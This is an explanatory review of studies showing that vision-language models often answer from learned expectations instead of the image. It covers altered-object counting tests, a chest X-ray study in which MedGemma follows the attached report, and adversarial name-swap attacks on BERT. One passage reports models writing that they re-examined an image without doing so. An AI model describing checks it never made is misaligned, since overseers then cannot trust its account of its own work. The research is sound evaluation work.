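A language model might not use the visual information it receives because it has learned to associate the subject with a particular answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering familiar subjects, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asking neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count or other expected answer.

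The 17.05% is an average over seven kinds of image. One kind is optical illusions, where the questions have only two possible answers and the models scored about 51%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. The models scored 2.1% on animals' legs. People also made mistakes under time limits, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96%.

A simple classifier trained on the output of image encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so that output did contain information about the legs. The encoders presumably came from open models, since outsiders can't inspect the internals of the five models that Vo and colleagues tested. The comparison with those five is therefore indirect.

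A wrong count can mean that a model did not use the visible parts or that it misread them. Either could lead a model to say that a five-legged dog has four legs, because four is both the usual count and only one off. Vo and colleagues' background test suggests that both occur. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points and reduced the share of responses giving the usual answer by 41 points, so roughly half of the responses that no longer gave the usual answer were still wrong.

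*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more clearly, using 554 pairs of normal and altered images. Many of the changes were larger, such as a giraffe with five heads. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Open-ended questions gave similar results.

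When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results barely changed, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. They used the image to identify the subject but then often gave the usual count for that subject. This resembles shortcut learning, since in ordinary pictures the subject predicts the count almost perfectly. Models were more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, giving the usual count in 64–67% of cases after a removal and 22–36% after an addition.

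Several measures raised accuracy on the altered images without retraining the models, but none by much:

| Measure | Models tested | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

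The first and last of these require someone to mark the relevant parts in advance, and the last figure uses the best of 12 settings for each model. Still, increasing attention only changes how much weight the visual tokens receive, so the gain from it shows that some of the missing evidence was already inside the model.

Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then declined. According to research cited in *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), models sometimes produce text about re-examining an image without doing so. A model's description of its reasoning therefore may not show whether it checked the image.

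### How newer models score

Newer models do better on Vo and colleagues' images. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *SABRE* that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on a combination of the counting and yes/no questions. The five models from 2025 averaged 17% on the counting questions and 25% on yes/no questions about altered images, so the improvement is large however the two are weighted. Some of it could come from training on similar examples, because the images have been public since 2025.

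On CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did best on altered images, with 64.6%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. These tests were run with reasoning switched off. None of the studies includes the flagship models released in late 2026, so they do not show how well the strongest current systems do.

Lan and colleagues also built a harder test by generating new images and keeping those on which Gemini 3.5 Flash failed. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. In one part, an unexpected object replaces an expected one, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. To succeed, a model has to answer four yes/no questions correctly, two about each version of the scene. The average success rate was 4.2%, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. Because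 the selection removed easier cases, these scores show that failures are still easy to find but don't measure how common they are. The failures don't seem to be caused by the images looking artificial, since Gemini counted parts correctly in 30% of 20 edited real photographs and 26% of the generated images.

The effect of altering an image also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on counting tasks fell from 93.2% with the original images to 15.1% with altered ones. On medical images it fell from 60.8% to 31.5%, but on industrial images it rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

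### When a written report accompanies the image

A model can also get an answer from text supplied with the image. A radiology report often states whether a patient has the finding being asked about, so a correct answer does not show whether the model used the X-ray. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested whether MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, used the image. They ran it twice on each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases from 293 patients. In the second run, they kept the report and question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another study, usually of the same patient.

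Asking 14 yes/no questions per case gave 44,786 comparisons. The model's answer changed in 4.26% of them when the report was present and in 20.94% when it was absent.

Many of these answers should have stayed the same, because two X-rays of one patient often show the same findings. According to labels taken from the studies' reports, the correct answer differed in about 21% of the comparisons. But with the report present, the model was no more likely to change its answer when the correct answer differed. Under a slightly different prompt, it kept its answer in 95.7% of comparisons where the label differed and 95.2% of those where it didn't.

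The image still had some influence on the model's scores, but much less on its answers. In 32% of comparisons with the report, the difference between log p(yes) and log p(no) moved by more than 0.5, while far fewer answers changed.

To find out what in the report made the difference, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues varied the text in a smaller test with one question per case:

| Text supplied with the X-ray | Answers that changed with the image |
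|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| Report without the sentences about the finding | 11.6% |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1% |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |

The sentences that answer the question appear to matter most, since the report without them did not reduce sensitivity. Neutral prose and standard clinical phrases reduced sensitivity somewhat. When the researchers reversed the report's statement about the finding, the model's answers matched the original label only 4.3% of the time, so the model followed the altered text.

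Warning the model that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image had almost no effect. Answers changed with the image in 1.50% of cases with the warning and 1.22% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The warning on CounterCount helped more, perhaps because the competing answer there came from the model's general expectations and not from a text it was given.

Following the report can be reasonable, because the report contains an expert's reading of the X-ray. The study had no independent readings to show when the model's answer did not match the image. Following the report is risky when it is mistaken, outdated or attached to the wrong image.

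Even without the report, the model does not interpret X-rays reliably. For five of the 14 questions, it answered "yes" almost regardless of the image. The report had a similar effect on three models from two other families, with differences of 13 to 20 points. Without it, their answers changed more often, but their answers about the substituted images were no more accurate than chance on the questions used for that comparison.

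### Training models to respond to changes

Training specifically for counting may help with altered objects. Vo and colleagues found that models trained to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on their test, about twice the accuracy of the five general models, and gave the expected wrong answer less than half as often. But these models differ from the others in many ways, so the counting training may not explain the difference. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models repeat their answer after someone alters an optical illusion. It proposes a more direct objective that would train models to reverse their answer when the visual evidence reverses.

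In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues cite Jacobsen and colleagues' work on images and look for the same failure in models that answer questions about a passage. One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When the question replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer, the language model BERT still answered "San Mateo", and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%. By searching through replacement names, they found such a question for 54.7% of the examples they attacked. In a sample of 100 successful attacks, 84% of the questions called for a different answer or had none. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) found that 12 other model configurations also struggled when the meaning of a text changed.

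Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT to respond "no answer" to altered questions. Training with random replacements reduced the attack's success rate to 18.9%, and training with replacements found by the attack reduced it to 28.3%. Overall accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. But with random replacements, the model's score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while its score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model responding "no answer" more often.
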